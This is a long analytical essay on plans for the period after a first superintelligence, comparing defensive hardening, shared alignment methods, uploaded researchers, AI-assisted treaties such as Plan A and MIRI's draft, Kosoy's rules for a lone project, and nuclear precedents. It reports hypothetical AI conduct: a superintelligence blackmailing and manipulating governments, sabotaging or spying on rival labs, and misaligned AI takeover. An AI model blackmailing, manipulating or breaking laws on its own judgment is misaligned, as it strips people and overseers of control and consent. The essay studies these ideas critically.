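These figures don't measure the cost of attack or defence very well. Deaths in war depend heavily on how many losses a country will accept before it gives up. One commenter noted that people put valuable things online only because they can mostly protect them, so a world with worse security would have a smaller internet, and the balance might seem just as stable to the people living there. The commenter also gave encryption as an example of a large shift towards defence. In the Second World War, teams of brilliant people could break an enemy's encryption, but today anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break.

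The claim that every attacker must also defend itself seems most doubtful for AI. An AI that no longer needs people to run its power stations could release a plague at little risk to itself, because plagues don't infect computers. A single large enough swing in the balance between attack and defence could also kill everyone, so a long record of swings that later reversed isn't much comfort.

quila's assumption of a safe superintelligence weakens some of Byrnes's reasons. Its operators would trust it with more power, and if it were well ahead it could gather large resources before a dangerous rival existed. It could also find attacks that people had never imagined and prepare for them. It would still have to get permission to protect other people's property, and it couldn't make factories and installers work instantly. If a later unsafe AI became equally intelligent, the defender would keep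 its preparations but lose its advantage in thinking. Herd expected defences of this kind to work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan far beyond human ability, so he thought they might buy months or years.

If the defences held against a superintelligence, they would achieve more than alignment can. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* explains that they would also protect people from a rogue state or company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Even a freely available superintelligence would no longer threaten humanity's existence. Nobody has shown that such defences are possible, and otto.barten and Martin concluded that people should prepare both for defence winning and for it losing.

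### A safe method for every lab

Instead of defending against unsafe AIs, a lab could try to stop others from building them by mistake. It would ask its superintelligence for a way to build aligned AI as quickly and cheaply as any other AI, then publish the method.

The 2013 race model shows why a safety method has to be competitive. In the model, precautions slow a team down, so a leader who is barely ahead has to drop most of them unless enmity between the teams is very low. If precautions didn't slow anyone down, every team could choose total safety without falling behind, and the risk would disappear even if the teams still hated each other.

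Mayer imagined a version that needs no software, only an article so clear and widely shared that its readers would find it hard to build a misaligned AI by accident. He counted this as a pivotal act, and liked that it wouldn't leave anyone in control of the world. otto.barten and Martin suggest a more modest approach, in which AI copies the best labs' safety measures to labs that lag behind, to academics and to open-source projects.

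Mayer's article could prevent only accidents. An alignment method makes an AI do what its operators intend, and some operators may intend to build a weapon or seize a government. Today they would have to worry that a powerful AI might turn on them, but the shared method would remove that worry. The method could include a safeguard that makes every AI refuse such orders, but these operators would leave it out.

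Others might refuse the method altogether because they do not believe that AI is dangerous, or because they suspect that a rival's superintelligence has hidden something in it. A few might want an AI to take over. Suppose 20 groups can build a superintelligence and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of adopting the method. The chance that all of them adopt it is 36 per cent. If cheaper chips raise the number of groups to 200, that chance falls almost to zero. Even if each of the 200 groups had a 99 per cent chance of adopting the method, the chance that all of them would do so is only 13 per cent.

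If everyone adopts the method, this plan passes the first of the three tests when the danger is an accident, but it fails that test when the danger is deliberate misuse. It does better on trust, because people can study a published method and try it on weak systems first. They would need to study it very carefully, though, since a hidden mistake would spread to every lab that copied the method. Sharing a method also threatens almost nobody. Even if a few groups refuse to use it, a defender would have far fewer unsafe AIs to deal with, so it makes sense to combine a shared method with defences.

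### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Arbital's plan for uploading fifty researchers needs the AI only to build the brain scanner. An uploaded researcher who thinks 10,000 times faster than normal would experience about 833 years in a calendar month. Fifty of them would do nearly 42,000 years of work in that month, about as much as 1,000 ordinary researchers could do in 42 years. Each would experience 2,500 years in three months, the shortest period Yudkowsky expected a careful project to have.

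This assumes that they can do all their work by thinking. If they need to spend a month training an AI model on ordinary chips, they will experience the wait as 833 years. The table shows how quickly such delays add up. It measures the work that has to happen at ordinary speed as a share of the time the whole project would take unaided.

| Share of work at ordinary speed | Overall speed-up | Years of progress per calendar month | Total for 50 researchers |
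|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 833 | 41,667 |
| 0.1% | 909 | 76 | 3,788 |
| 1% | 99 | 8 | 413 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.8 | 42 |

If a tenth of the work needs outside experiments, the project would make about two and a half years of progress in three months. That would be useful, but far less than the centuries in Arbital's example. The uploads would lose little of their speed advantage if alignment research is mostly mathematics, but nearly all of it if the research depends on testing real systems.

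The plan may also come too late. A common objection is that anyone able to run human minds quickly on computers would already have AI beyond human level, and so would their rivals. Another forum writer answered that a limited AI could design a factory for the very fast computers the uploads need. Someone else doubted that an early AI would have enough experimental data about human brains to copy one. The AI might instead build a general system for copying living tissue, which people would test on increasingly complex animals before scanning a person. This would suit the preference for tasks that people can inspect, but it would take time. Even then, a person's friends might not notice if the upload had lost some judgement or kindness.

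One forum writer argued that even a project with no competitors left might have little time, because pressure to hurry can come from inside it. In the writer's example, the UN Security Council authorises an AI that shuts down every unauthorised project, and voters around the world must then quickly choose the goals of a permanent successor. All the proposals are good except one, whose flaw would be obvious if anyone explained it, but nobody may find it in time. If voters pick that one, humanity lives very happily for a few dozen generations and gradually dies out. The example shows that more time to think doesn't help people who must decide before they have used it, though it doesn't show that such pressure is likely. Fifty uploads who quarrelled after a few subjective decades might impose a deadline on themselves within days of outside time.

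The uploads' research doesn't stop other labs from continuing their own. If one of those labs builds an unsafe superintelligence during the second month, the research helps only if the uploads have already found a way to protect the world from it. The plan might also frighten rivals. Mayer accepted that after an upload, someone would still have a great deal of control over the world. To a foreign government, fifty people with a 2,500-year head start would look much like a decisive lead, whatever they said they were working on.

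### Monitoring and force that remain

How much monitoring and force these plans need depends mainly on what happens to people who refuse to take part.

| Measure | What someone must watch | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters and software with proofs | Whether the protection works | They remain exposed, and attackers may use their computers against others |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Every company that sells it | Governments penalise or close the company |
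| Detectors and pulse emitters | Every computer that could run a dangerous AI | Someone destroys their equipment |
| A safe method for every lab | Every group able to build a powerful AI | Someone stops them, or the defences have to hold |
| Uploaded researchers | The uploads themselves, and rivals' progress | Nothing, until the uploads recommend something |

Uploaded researchers would still have to decide whether to use force against other labs. Bensinger, who preferred uploading to melting GPUs, thought thousands of fast uploads could track the world's progress towards AGI and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. That would destroy much less property than a general shutdown, but it would still involve surveillance followed by force. One commenter went further and proposed that the first upload become an "AI tzar" who controls all other AI development through extensive surveillance.

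Herd expected the early attempts to be cruder. If AI progresses fairly slowly, the first AGI won't be able to build nanomachines, so its operators would have to hack existing projects and then set up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. He thought this might fail or escalate to nuclear war. A superintelligence with more time could rely more on protection that people accept willingly, which would leave fewer projects to watch. With safe air, secure software and a shared method of alignment, inspectors might need to visit only the few data centres large enough to overcome the defences, instead of monitoring every computer on Earth.

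## Alternatives that work through persuasion, agreement and published rules

Air filters and safe methods protect only the people who accept them, so a superintelligence could try to influence people's decisions. It could give them better information or help rival governments agree on a treaty. Its owners could also publish rules in advance for how they will use it.

### When some people stay unpersuaded

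The simplest plan of this kind is Mayer's imaginary article that keeps its readers from building a misaligned AI by accident. Mayer thought that control still exists in this story, but in the readers' own brains, because what they have learned limits what they will build. When someone asked whether the plan would still work if a person wanted to end the world, he answered that it works only if the article reaches everyone who might build a misaligned AI by accident, now or in the future, and nobody wants to build one on purpose. He thought that even if someone did want to, so many informed readers might still bring about effective regulation.

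Regulation requires persuading far fewer people, because a law needs only a majority of legislators, while an article meant to teach developers fails if it misses one of them. The plan suggested under quila's post, in which an AI's arguments inspire political reform, would work this way. Once the law passes, the police enforce it on everyone who wasn't convinced. Most people would find that much more acceptable than sabotage, since a developer gets a warning, a hearing and an appeal. But the law doesn't apply abroad, so a foreign government that remains unconvinced can continue developing AI. Mayer argued that regulation able to prevent misaligned AGI requires some institution with a great deal of control over the world, which people who prefer regulation to pivotal acts tend to forget.

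How the majority came about also matters. Critch counts machine-made media campaigns against competitors as forcible, yet the demonstrations he recommended could also lead a government to close a lab. The difference is that the campaigns break the norms of public communication. By that standard, ten million messages from invented citizens would be forcible even if every claim in them were true. One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suggested AI-driven propaganda as a pivotal act that might not anger governments. Another replied that a team able to do this would in effect be a world government.

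### Telling argument from manipulation

Kosoy's rules for a project with an aligned superintelligence let the AI use superhuman persuasion only to argue for a valid conclusion, with valid arguments, and without going against the interests of the person it persuades. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) distinguishes mainly between AI that helps people reach correct beliefs and AI that persuades them of false ones, and recommends laws against bad persuasion.

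A correct conclusion isn't enough by itself, because an AI could frighten a minister into the right policy with an invented story. Valid arguments aren't quite enough either, because an AI that knows thousands of true facts could pick the twelve most likely to persuade a particular minister. There is no agreed standard for this kind of selection, even in journalism, where a reporter who makes up an interview will probably lose their job but one who leaves out inconvenient facts usually keeps it.

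To separate the cases, it helps to ask whether the method would work equally well for a false conclusion and whether it would still work if the listener knew how it was done.

| Method | Works as well for a false conclusion? | Still works if the listener knows the method? |
|---|---|---|
| A test that other engineers can repeat | No, because the test would fail | Yes |
| True facts chosen to suit one listener | Often | Less well, because the listener would ask for the rest |
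| Letters from invented citizens | Yes | No |
| Blackmail | Yes | Yes, because the victim already knows |

Blackmail passes the second check, openness, so passing it doesn't prove that persuasion is honest. The hardest case is persuasion through selected facts. The obvious remedy is to let opponents respond with help from their own AI advisers, but this works only if those advisers are nearly as capable as the superintelligence. AI systems are already persuasive in experiments, and a superintelligence would presumably be much more persuasive.

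A commenter on Mayer's post told a story that mixes honest and dishonest methods. Someone builds a superintelligence that is only somewhat aligned and asks it to do alignment research. The AI answers that creating it was an extremely dangerous gamble and that it will shut down. First, it blackmails and fast-talks the major governments into banning AI research, and publishes clear evidence that it could have done far worse. The evidence is the more durable part of this plan, because ministers who realise that an AI blackmailed them have a reason to repeal the ban as soon as the AI has shut down.

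Mayer imagined an AI that produces rigorous mathematical arguments, or experiments, showing how AI systems go wrong, until people are convinced enough to stop. Mistakes in this work would do relatively little harm. If half the dangers the AI describes turn out not to be real, researchers have wasted some time, whereas a mistaken proof that a system is safe could kill everyone. Mayer also warned that an AI able to do this might already be dangerous, that its explanations might help people build more capable systems, and that solving the problems it describes might leave researchers falsely confident.

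Evidence that an AI is dangerous is also evidence that it is powerful. The same commenter had described, without recommending it, a misaligned AI that narrowly fails to take over but kills so many people that the major powers ban AI. Mayer gave this less than a 10 per cent chance of producing a lasting ban, because governments might hurry to build their own AGI, each believing it would do a better job. A demonstration without any deaths could have the same effect on a general who sees only what the AI could do to his enemies.

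### A treaty that an AI helps to write

A treaty can win over a government that no argument would persuade, because it offers something in return for stopping. A superintelligence could search for terms that every side prefers to a race. It could also invent inspection equipment that reveals only whether a data centre is training a forbidden model. That would answer a common complaint, reported in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, that countries will refuse monitoring that leaks their trade secrets.

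The rival would have to trust an AI that somebody else built, though how much depends on the AI's job. The rival's lawyers can read a draft treaty, and its own AI can search the text for traps. An inspection device is harder to check, but the rival could take a sample apart or build its own from the plans. If the AI also decides when someone has broken the treaty and what happens next, the rival has to trust every decision the AI makes. So an AI could most easily help with drafting, and governments would have most reason to keep enforcement under human control.

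*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by forecasters at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, includes a negotiated ending. As summarised in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025), the United States concentrates its computing power and brings outside overseers and researchers into the leading lab. The lab redesigns its AI so that people can read the AI's reasoning and catch misalignment as it appears. The resulting superintelligence gives expert advice to a committee of company leaders and officials and answers to them. By then China also has a weaker, misaligned superintelligence, and the United States negotiates a deal.

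The scenario shows what a treaty between unequal superintelligences might look like, but it isn't evidence that one would hold. China's leaders in the scenario rely on a misaligned adviser, so they can't be sure that the terms serve them, and they face a stronger rival that could later demand more. They would need to be highly confident in American promises, as in the models of preventive attack. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered in the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control.

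### Slowdowns that need no superintelligence

Governments could also agree to slow down before anyone has a superintelligence. In July 2026 the same forecasters, the AI Futures Project, published a plan for this, *AI 2040*, which they called a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The subtitle calls the proposal, Plan A, "the least bad plan we currently know of".

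Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the deal would work between governments that don't trust each other:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous amounts of electricity that large data centres use. The forecasters estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent of them.
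3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors inspect the other's work.

The two countries would then raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people, keep these in guarded data centres, and have them work on alignment. Once the countries were very sure that their AIs were aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would give the AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continued to make ordinary policy. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, note that even with this slowdown the economy would roughly double every year.

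The plan has a deadline because agreements break down. Alexander points out that START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before the last expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Hidden chips are another reason to hurry, although the forecasters calculate that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors had missed.

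MIRI has drafted a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades. It bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in total, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and does not restrict smaller ones. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the draft would allow. The draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect.

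The three plans differ in who enforces them.

| Plan | Effect on AI development | Who enforces it | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Superintelligence already exists | The United States, which has the stronger AI | They negotiate with a stronger rival |
| Plan A | Slows it until about 2040 | The United States and China, which inspect each other | Chip makers don't supply them. If one of the two powers cheats, the other can start racing again |
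| MIRI's draft | Halts progress towards superintelligence | A council led by the United States and China, with international inspectors | Sanctions and visa bans, then disruption of their projects |

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require members to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against countries that haven't joined. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI included destroying infrastructure among the possible penalties for violators. If a government refuses the treaty, other governments could therefore destroy its data centres. That is force by Critch's definition, but he accepted this kind because public authorities would use it under rules published beforehand. Plan A relies less on force while both great powers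 cooperate. If they don't, the same document sketches a Plan B in which the United States sabotages China, according to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained*.

Both agreements depend on finding chips, and even a small percentage of a country's chips can be a large number. Suppose one country has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s and another has seven times as many. If each hid 1.5 per cent of its chips, the first would have the equivalent of 22,500 hidden H100s and the second 157,500. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the first country's hidden chips would reach MIRI's upper limit in about 31 hours, and the second country's in just over four. One such run wouldn't produce a superintelligence, but the short times show why MIRI doesn't rely on counting chips alone. *Article IX* of the annotated treaty would place auditors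 inside organisations that used to do AI research. The first country's negotiators would surely also notice that the same percentage lets the second country hide seven times as many chips.

Better algorithms would make hidden chips more useful. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one reader wanted criminal penalties for spreading new AI research, to stop anyone from publishing a method that runs on modest hardware. In Axios' *First look* at the plan, Kokotajlo favours openness about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained AI. One of the plan's authors replied to the reader that restricting what researchers may say would probably make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant asked what would happen if inspectors from both countries learned of a very efficient method and kept it secret. Each government could then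 run superintelligences without the other knowing. The first reader thought this better than publication but still expected extinction within three years.

Critics have doubted that the systems Plan A needs could be ready in time. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that by the project's own assessment many essential verification systems don't exist, yet the scenario moves from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Friedman also thinks the scenario treats Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, as a side issue. A superintelligence could help with the technical part of Friedman's objection by designing the missing equipment, but a deal that waits for superintelligence can't prevent the race to build it.

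The political half is harder. The plan assumes that America makes good decisions, and Alexander reports that its authors hope AI forecasters will earn enough trust to guide voters and politicians. It makes sense to test such forecasters early, on questions whose answers nobody yet cares about, because people will be tempted to call an AI unreliable once it contradicts them. Even a trusted forecast may change little. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that inspections can expose evidence but can't force officials to report unwelcome findings or a president to correct a mistake that flatters him. Scher and his colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement didn't exist, though they thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once.

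### Kosoy's rules for a project acting alone

Kosoy asked what a project should do if it can build an aligned superintelligence by itself but can't create a competent multinational one. Her answer is a set of public commitments, and nobody else has answered quila's question in as much detail:

1. **No regret.** The project never makes anyone predictably regret having supported it, or having not opposed it. Kosoy was by far the most confident of this rule and thought that in an ideal world it would be nearly sufficient.
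2. **Obedience to law.** On Earth, the project obeys international law, and local law at least where the two are consistent. It may still hand out cures for diseases and ageing, supply cheap food, and lobby for reforms.
3. **First exception.** It may break any law if this is absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe at least as bad as a nuclear war, and only as far as necessary.
4. **Space colonies.** It builds utopian societies in space and invites most people on Earth to move there.
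5. **Second exception.** It may offer a place in the colonies to prisoners who face execution, or whose treatment violates international rules, even if local law allows their imprisonment. Their home country may then banish them from Earth for good and block contact that would help them break its laws.
6. **Compensation.** It makes up for economic damage caused by emigration or by its other activities, for example by sending robots to replace lost workers.
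7. **Neutrality.** It doesn't intervene directly in international conflicts or upset the balance of power by supplying weapons technology, unless this is absolutely necessary to prevent massive violations of international law and human rights.
8. **Honest persuasion.** It limits superhuman persuasion as described above.

The first exception provides most of the world's protection. Kosoy gives the example of a lab about to build an unaligned AI that would kill millions of people. If the project can't persuade the lab to stop or convince the authorities in time, it may sabotage the lab. The other rules mostly restrain the project or share its benefits, such as cures and colonies, which would improve many people's lives but wouldn't stop that lab.

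This is still much gentler than burning all GPUs, because sabotage is a last resort, targets one lab, and goes no further than necessary. Labs whose work is safe would have little to fear if they trusted the project's judgement. But if Yudkowsky is right that a single unsafe superintelligence is fatal, the exception applies to every lab that comes close to building one. For those labs, the main difference from a general shutdown is that they would be stopped later.

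To wait until the last moment, the project would also have to monitor other labs closely enough to know when that moment had come. Reading their files without permission would usually break the law it had promised to obey. It could rely on inspections that the labs had accepted, or it could claim that the exception covers spying as well as sabotage. If it chose to spy, it would be breaking into every serious lab in the world long before it found a dangerous one.

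One commenter asked how Kosoy could know in advance that a single project could protect the world in this way. She replied that she would only need to know that her AI was aligned, which she expected to learn from detailed mathematical theory, with experiments and other sciences supporting its assumptions. The commenter had suggested a useful standard: choose an act that works if your theory of the world is right and does no harm if it is wrong. Free medicine meets this standard because sick people benefit even if the project never gains a decisive lead, whereas a project that sabotages a harmless lab by mistake has attacked innocent people. The commenter was particularly worried that someone might persuade themselves that a nuclear war would prevent superhuman AI. Such a person would also believe that the first exception applied to them, so the words "absolutely necessary" restrain only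 people, or AIs, with good judgement.

Kosoy offered a more cautious version, limited to catastrophes that would spread to the colonies. That limit would reduce the occasions for breaking the law, but it would probably make little difference for an unaligned superintelligence, which would be unlikely to stay on Earth.

As first written, the no-regret rule forbade making people regret that they supported the project or failed to oppose it, but a commenter noticed that it didn't clearly forbid punishing them for failing to support it. Suppose two projects are equally likely to win, and each threatens anyone who isn't on its side. Someone who backs one has a 50 per cent chance of punishment, while someone who stays neutral is certain to be punished. Everyone then has a reason to choose a side, which is the opposite of what quila wanted. Kosoy had never intended such punishment and agreed that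 the rule should exclude it. She proposed adding that the project makes no threats, meaning that it doesn't try to change people's incentives in ways they would have been better off committing in advance to ignore.

The rules can also conflict with each other. A dictator who holds political prisoners could foresee the project taking them to space without his consent, and would predictably regret not having opposed it. Kosoy considered dropping the second exception, though she found the implications unpleasant. Compensation can similarly conflict with the neutrality rule, since providing robots to replace emigrants in factories might upset the balance of power if the robots can also make artillery shells.

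The limit on persuasion does not define a person's interests. One commenter gave the example of a North Korean soldier. An AI could persuade him to flee to the West, where he might be stuck with jobs nobody else wants, or to stay loyal, in which case his children would grow up in North Korea. It could probably find valid arguments for both. Similarly, closing an AI lab might save its founder's life but cost her a fortune, and she might sincerely care more about finishing her work than about either. If she defines her own interests, the project may hardly be able to argue with her at all, but the rule gives her little protection from the AI if the AI defines them.

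Rival governments might worry most about space, because Kosoy's promise to obey the law applies on Earth and nearly all the resources within reach of a superintelligence lie elsewhere. One commenter expected space colonies to take decades even with a superintelligence's help. Kosoy answered that nanotechnology might be faster, that the best life was probably as an upload in virtual reality, and that decades would be acceptable if the project had already ended ageing and the danger from unaligned AI. A government might accept all this and still see one company's AI in control of the solar system, under published rules that rivals could judge but not enforce.

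### If the least scrupulous actor moves first

Kosoy's rules are for a well-intentioned project that is far ahead. Herd worried about a slower transition, in which several people or governments control AGIs that can improve themselves. He thought the worst of them would tend to act first and so control the future. A decent person wouldn't start by telling an AGI to hide, make itself much more intelligent and build an army of robots, let alone provoke a nuclear war that improves their own chances of winning. Someone with selfish plans would find those orders easier to give.

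The danger grows with the number of people who could give such orders. Suppose each of them will attack once the chance of success reaches a personal threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. With two people, the lower threshold is 33 per cent on average. With nine, the lowest is 10 per cent on average, so somebody will probably attack while the odds are still very poor. Real thresholds won't be spread so evenly, and a failed attack may leave the others alive and better prepared, but the intentions of the most reckless member still matter much more than the group's average.

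Herd also feared that careful people would put off a pivotal act until it had become much bloodier. Kosoy's first exception would add to the delay, because it requires the project to try persuasion and then go to the authorities before it breaks the law. Her rules would also be public, so a rival preparing an attack would know the project was going to take both steps first.

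## What nuclear history and crisis games show about a decisive lead

From the summer of 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Some eminent people wanted it to exploit that lead before the Soviet Union caught up. The American government instead offered to put atomic energy under international control, but failed to get an agreement. No other government or company has come so close to the position that a lab with the first superintelligence would be in, although the American lead was weaker than it looked.

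### The monopoly America didn't use

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and worked on the atomic bomb, favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. According to his 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, he said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Writers usually date the remark to about 1950, after the first Soviet nuclear test, so he apparently thought even a shrinking lead was worth using.

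In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy and threaten war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give in. If Stalin didn't, Russell thought it better to fight while only the West had the bomb. He later denied having said this, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview.

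Their reasoning is close to the three-step case for shutting down AI labs that Critch rejected: the technology is deadly, a second owner will probably cause a catastrophe, and so the first owner must act while it can. But in the 77 years since the Soviet Union got its bomb, there has been no nuclear war, though it came close to one with the United States over Cuba in 1962. This should make people less confident that a short lead leaves no choice but force. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because a government with nuclear weapons holds back for fear that its enemy would destroy it in return, and he expects an unaligned superintelligence to have nothing to fear from retaliation.

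America's leaders had practical reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the American stockpile held 9 bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in the middle of 1948. None of the 50 was ready to use, because each had to be assembled by a team of 39 people over two days. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee led by the air force general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. It expected 2.7 million deaths, but it didn't expect the Soviet government to surrender or the Soviet army to lose its ability to advance into western Europe.

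Moral and political concerns also weighed against preventive war. NSC-68, the government's 1950 strategy review, rejected it partly because the attack might fail and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. The Secretary of the Navy publicly suggested such a war that August, and a week later President Truman told the country that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

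The Americans also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month. A government that relied on this estimate and waited until the last moment to act would have been almost four years late. Kosoy's first exception allows a project to sabotage a dangerous lab once nothing else will prevent a catastrophe. Applying it would require much better intelligence than the CIA had.

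America's restraint during its nuclear monopoly is weak evidence about whether the owner of a decisive superintelligence would leave its rivals alone. The bomb was not decisive, and nobody can tell how much of the restraint came from principle and how much from a shortage of bombs. A superintelligence that could disable an opponent's forces in an afternoon, killing few people, would remove the practical objections to attacking and leave only the moral and political ones.

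### An offer the Soviet Union refused

In early 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity authority, oversaw a report on how the world could control atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, did much of the thinking behind it. As Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts, the report concluded that ordinary inspections and policing would not be enough. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take control of the world's uranium and thorium, from the mines onwards, and that the United States give up its bombs once the controls were working.

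This arrangement made cheating easier to recognise. Under ordinary inspections, inspectors have to work out whether a uranium mine serves a power station or a bomb. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The report also proposed spreading the Authority's plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would be alarmed, and they would have plants of their own and perhaps a year to respond.

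The plan relied partly on the hope that engineers could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could readily turn it into a bomb. Within weeks, other scientists warned that denaturing gave less protection than the report had suggested. Sokolski (2025), in *Early International Nuclear Controls*, asks how the planners' expectations about the next nuclear war shaped which activities they listed as safe or dangerous. Anyone drafting a treaty to limit AI training runs faces the same difficulty, because they must decide what is safe before they fully understand the technology.

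Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to turn the report into what Los Alamos National Laboratory describes as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. Baruch presented it to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 and told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He had added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power should be able to veto them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a treaty that reversed the order of the steps.

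| | First step | When America gives up its bombs | Who deals with violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal report | An international authority takes over mines and dangerous plants | After the controls are in place | Other governments, which have time to respond |
| Baruch Plan | The same, with thorough inspections | After the controls are in place | The UN, with no veto |
| Soviet proposal | Every country promises not to make or use atomic weapons | Within three months of the treaty taking effect | Each country's own courts, and a Security Council that keeps the veto |

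The order of steps in the Baruch Plan mattered most. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while America kept its bombs, and then rely on America to give them up. Signore Galilei calls this a "pinky promise". The same commitment problem makes declining states attack, but here it led the weaker state to refuse a deal. Even if America had kept its promise, it would still have known how to build more bombs. Inspectors might also have found Soviet military sites that American bombers could later hit. Most UN members sided with Washington, so without a veto Moscow could expect to lose any dispute about violations.

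American actions during the talks didn't help. On 1 July, just over two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over its own old warships at Bikini Atoll. On 1 August, Truman signed a law against sharing atomic secrets, even with Britain. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet consent. Talks continued until the Soviet test, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

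A fairer offer might have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, his spies had supplied him with the design of an American bomb, and he could expect to have his own within a few years. To win him over, the United States would have had to offer something he valued more than the bomb. A lab that hopes to calm its rivals with generous terms has a similar problem, because the rivals closest to a superintelligence have the least reason to accept.

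Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the period from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing powerful technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government can safely endorse a plan it expects the other side to reject. They also thought that secrecy may do harm, that technical experts need political skill to have influence, and that policy may look more like muddling through than grand strategy. Those last findings count against any plan in which a lab designs a settlement it considers fair and expects governments to agree.

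A superintelligence might help with some of this by drafting steps small enough for both sides to take at the same time, so that neither has to go first, and by designing inspections that reveal nothing about military bases. But it can't make the leader forget how to build another. A lab that deleted its superintelligence to reassure a rival would still have the researchers, the data centre and the knowledge that the method works.

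Circumstances in 1946 were unusually favourable to bold proposals. According to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world affairs help extreme-sounding plans become official policy. Both were present after Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do. The compilation warns that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments have to control them.

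The two superpowers eventually limited their nuclear weapons, signing agreements in Moscow in 1972. By then each side had thousands of warheads and neither could impose its will on the other. As Washington prepared for the next round of talks, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* reviewed that plan's failure for lessons. One case can't establish a rule, but the 1972 agreements fit the argument that a promise is easier to accept from an equal than from somebody who will soon be able to ignore it. Signore Galilei draws a more modest lesson, that partial and targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. An example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957 with far weaker powers than Baruch had wanted.

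### Destroying one reactor, and a thousand centrifuges

Governments have used force against a rival's nuclear programme without starting a general war. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet switched on. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The raid destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never rebuilt it.

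The raid seems, however, to have strengthened Iraq's wish for a bomb. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had until then been drifting towards the option of a weapon without a dedicated programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and both French engineers and the IAEA would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein set up a uranium enrichment programme that he kept secret from inspectors. By a commonly cited estimate, the staff grew from about 400 people to about 7,000. Iraq was getting close to a weapon when it lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to let inspectors in.

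Defenders of the raid reply that enriching uranium was slower and harder, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Both accounts may be right. The raid probably delayed Iraq's easiest path to a bomb but also made Iraq try much harder on a hidden one, so overall it could have set the program back several years or sped it up.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, broke centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

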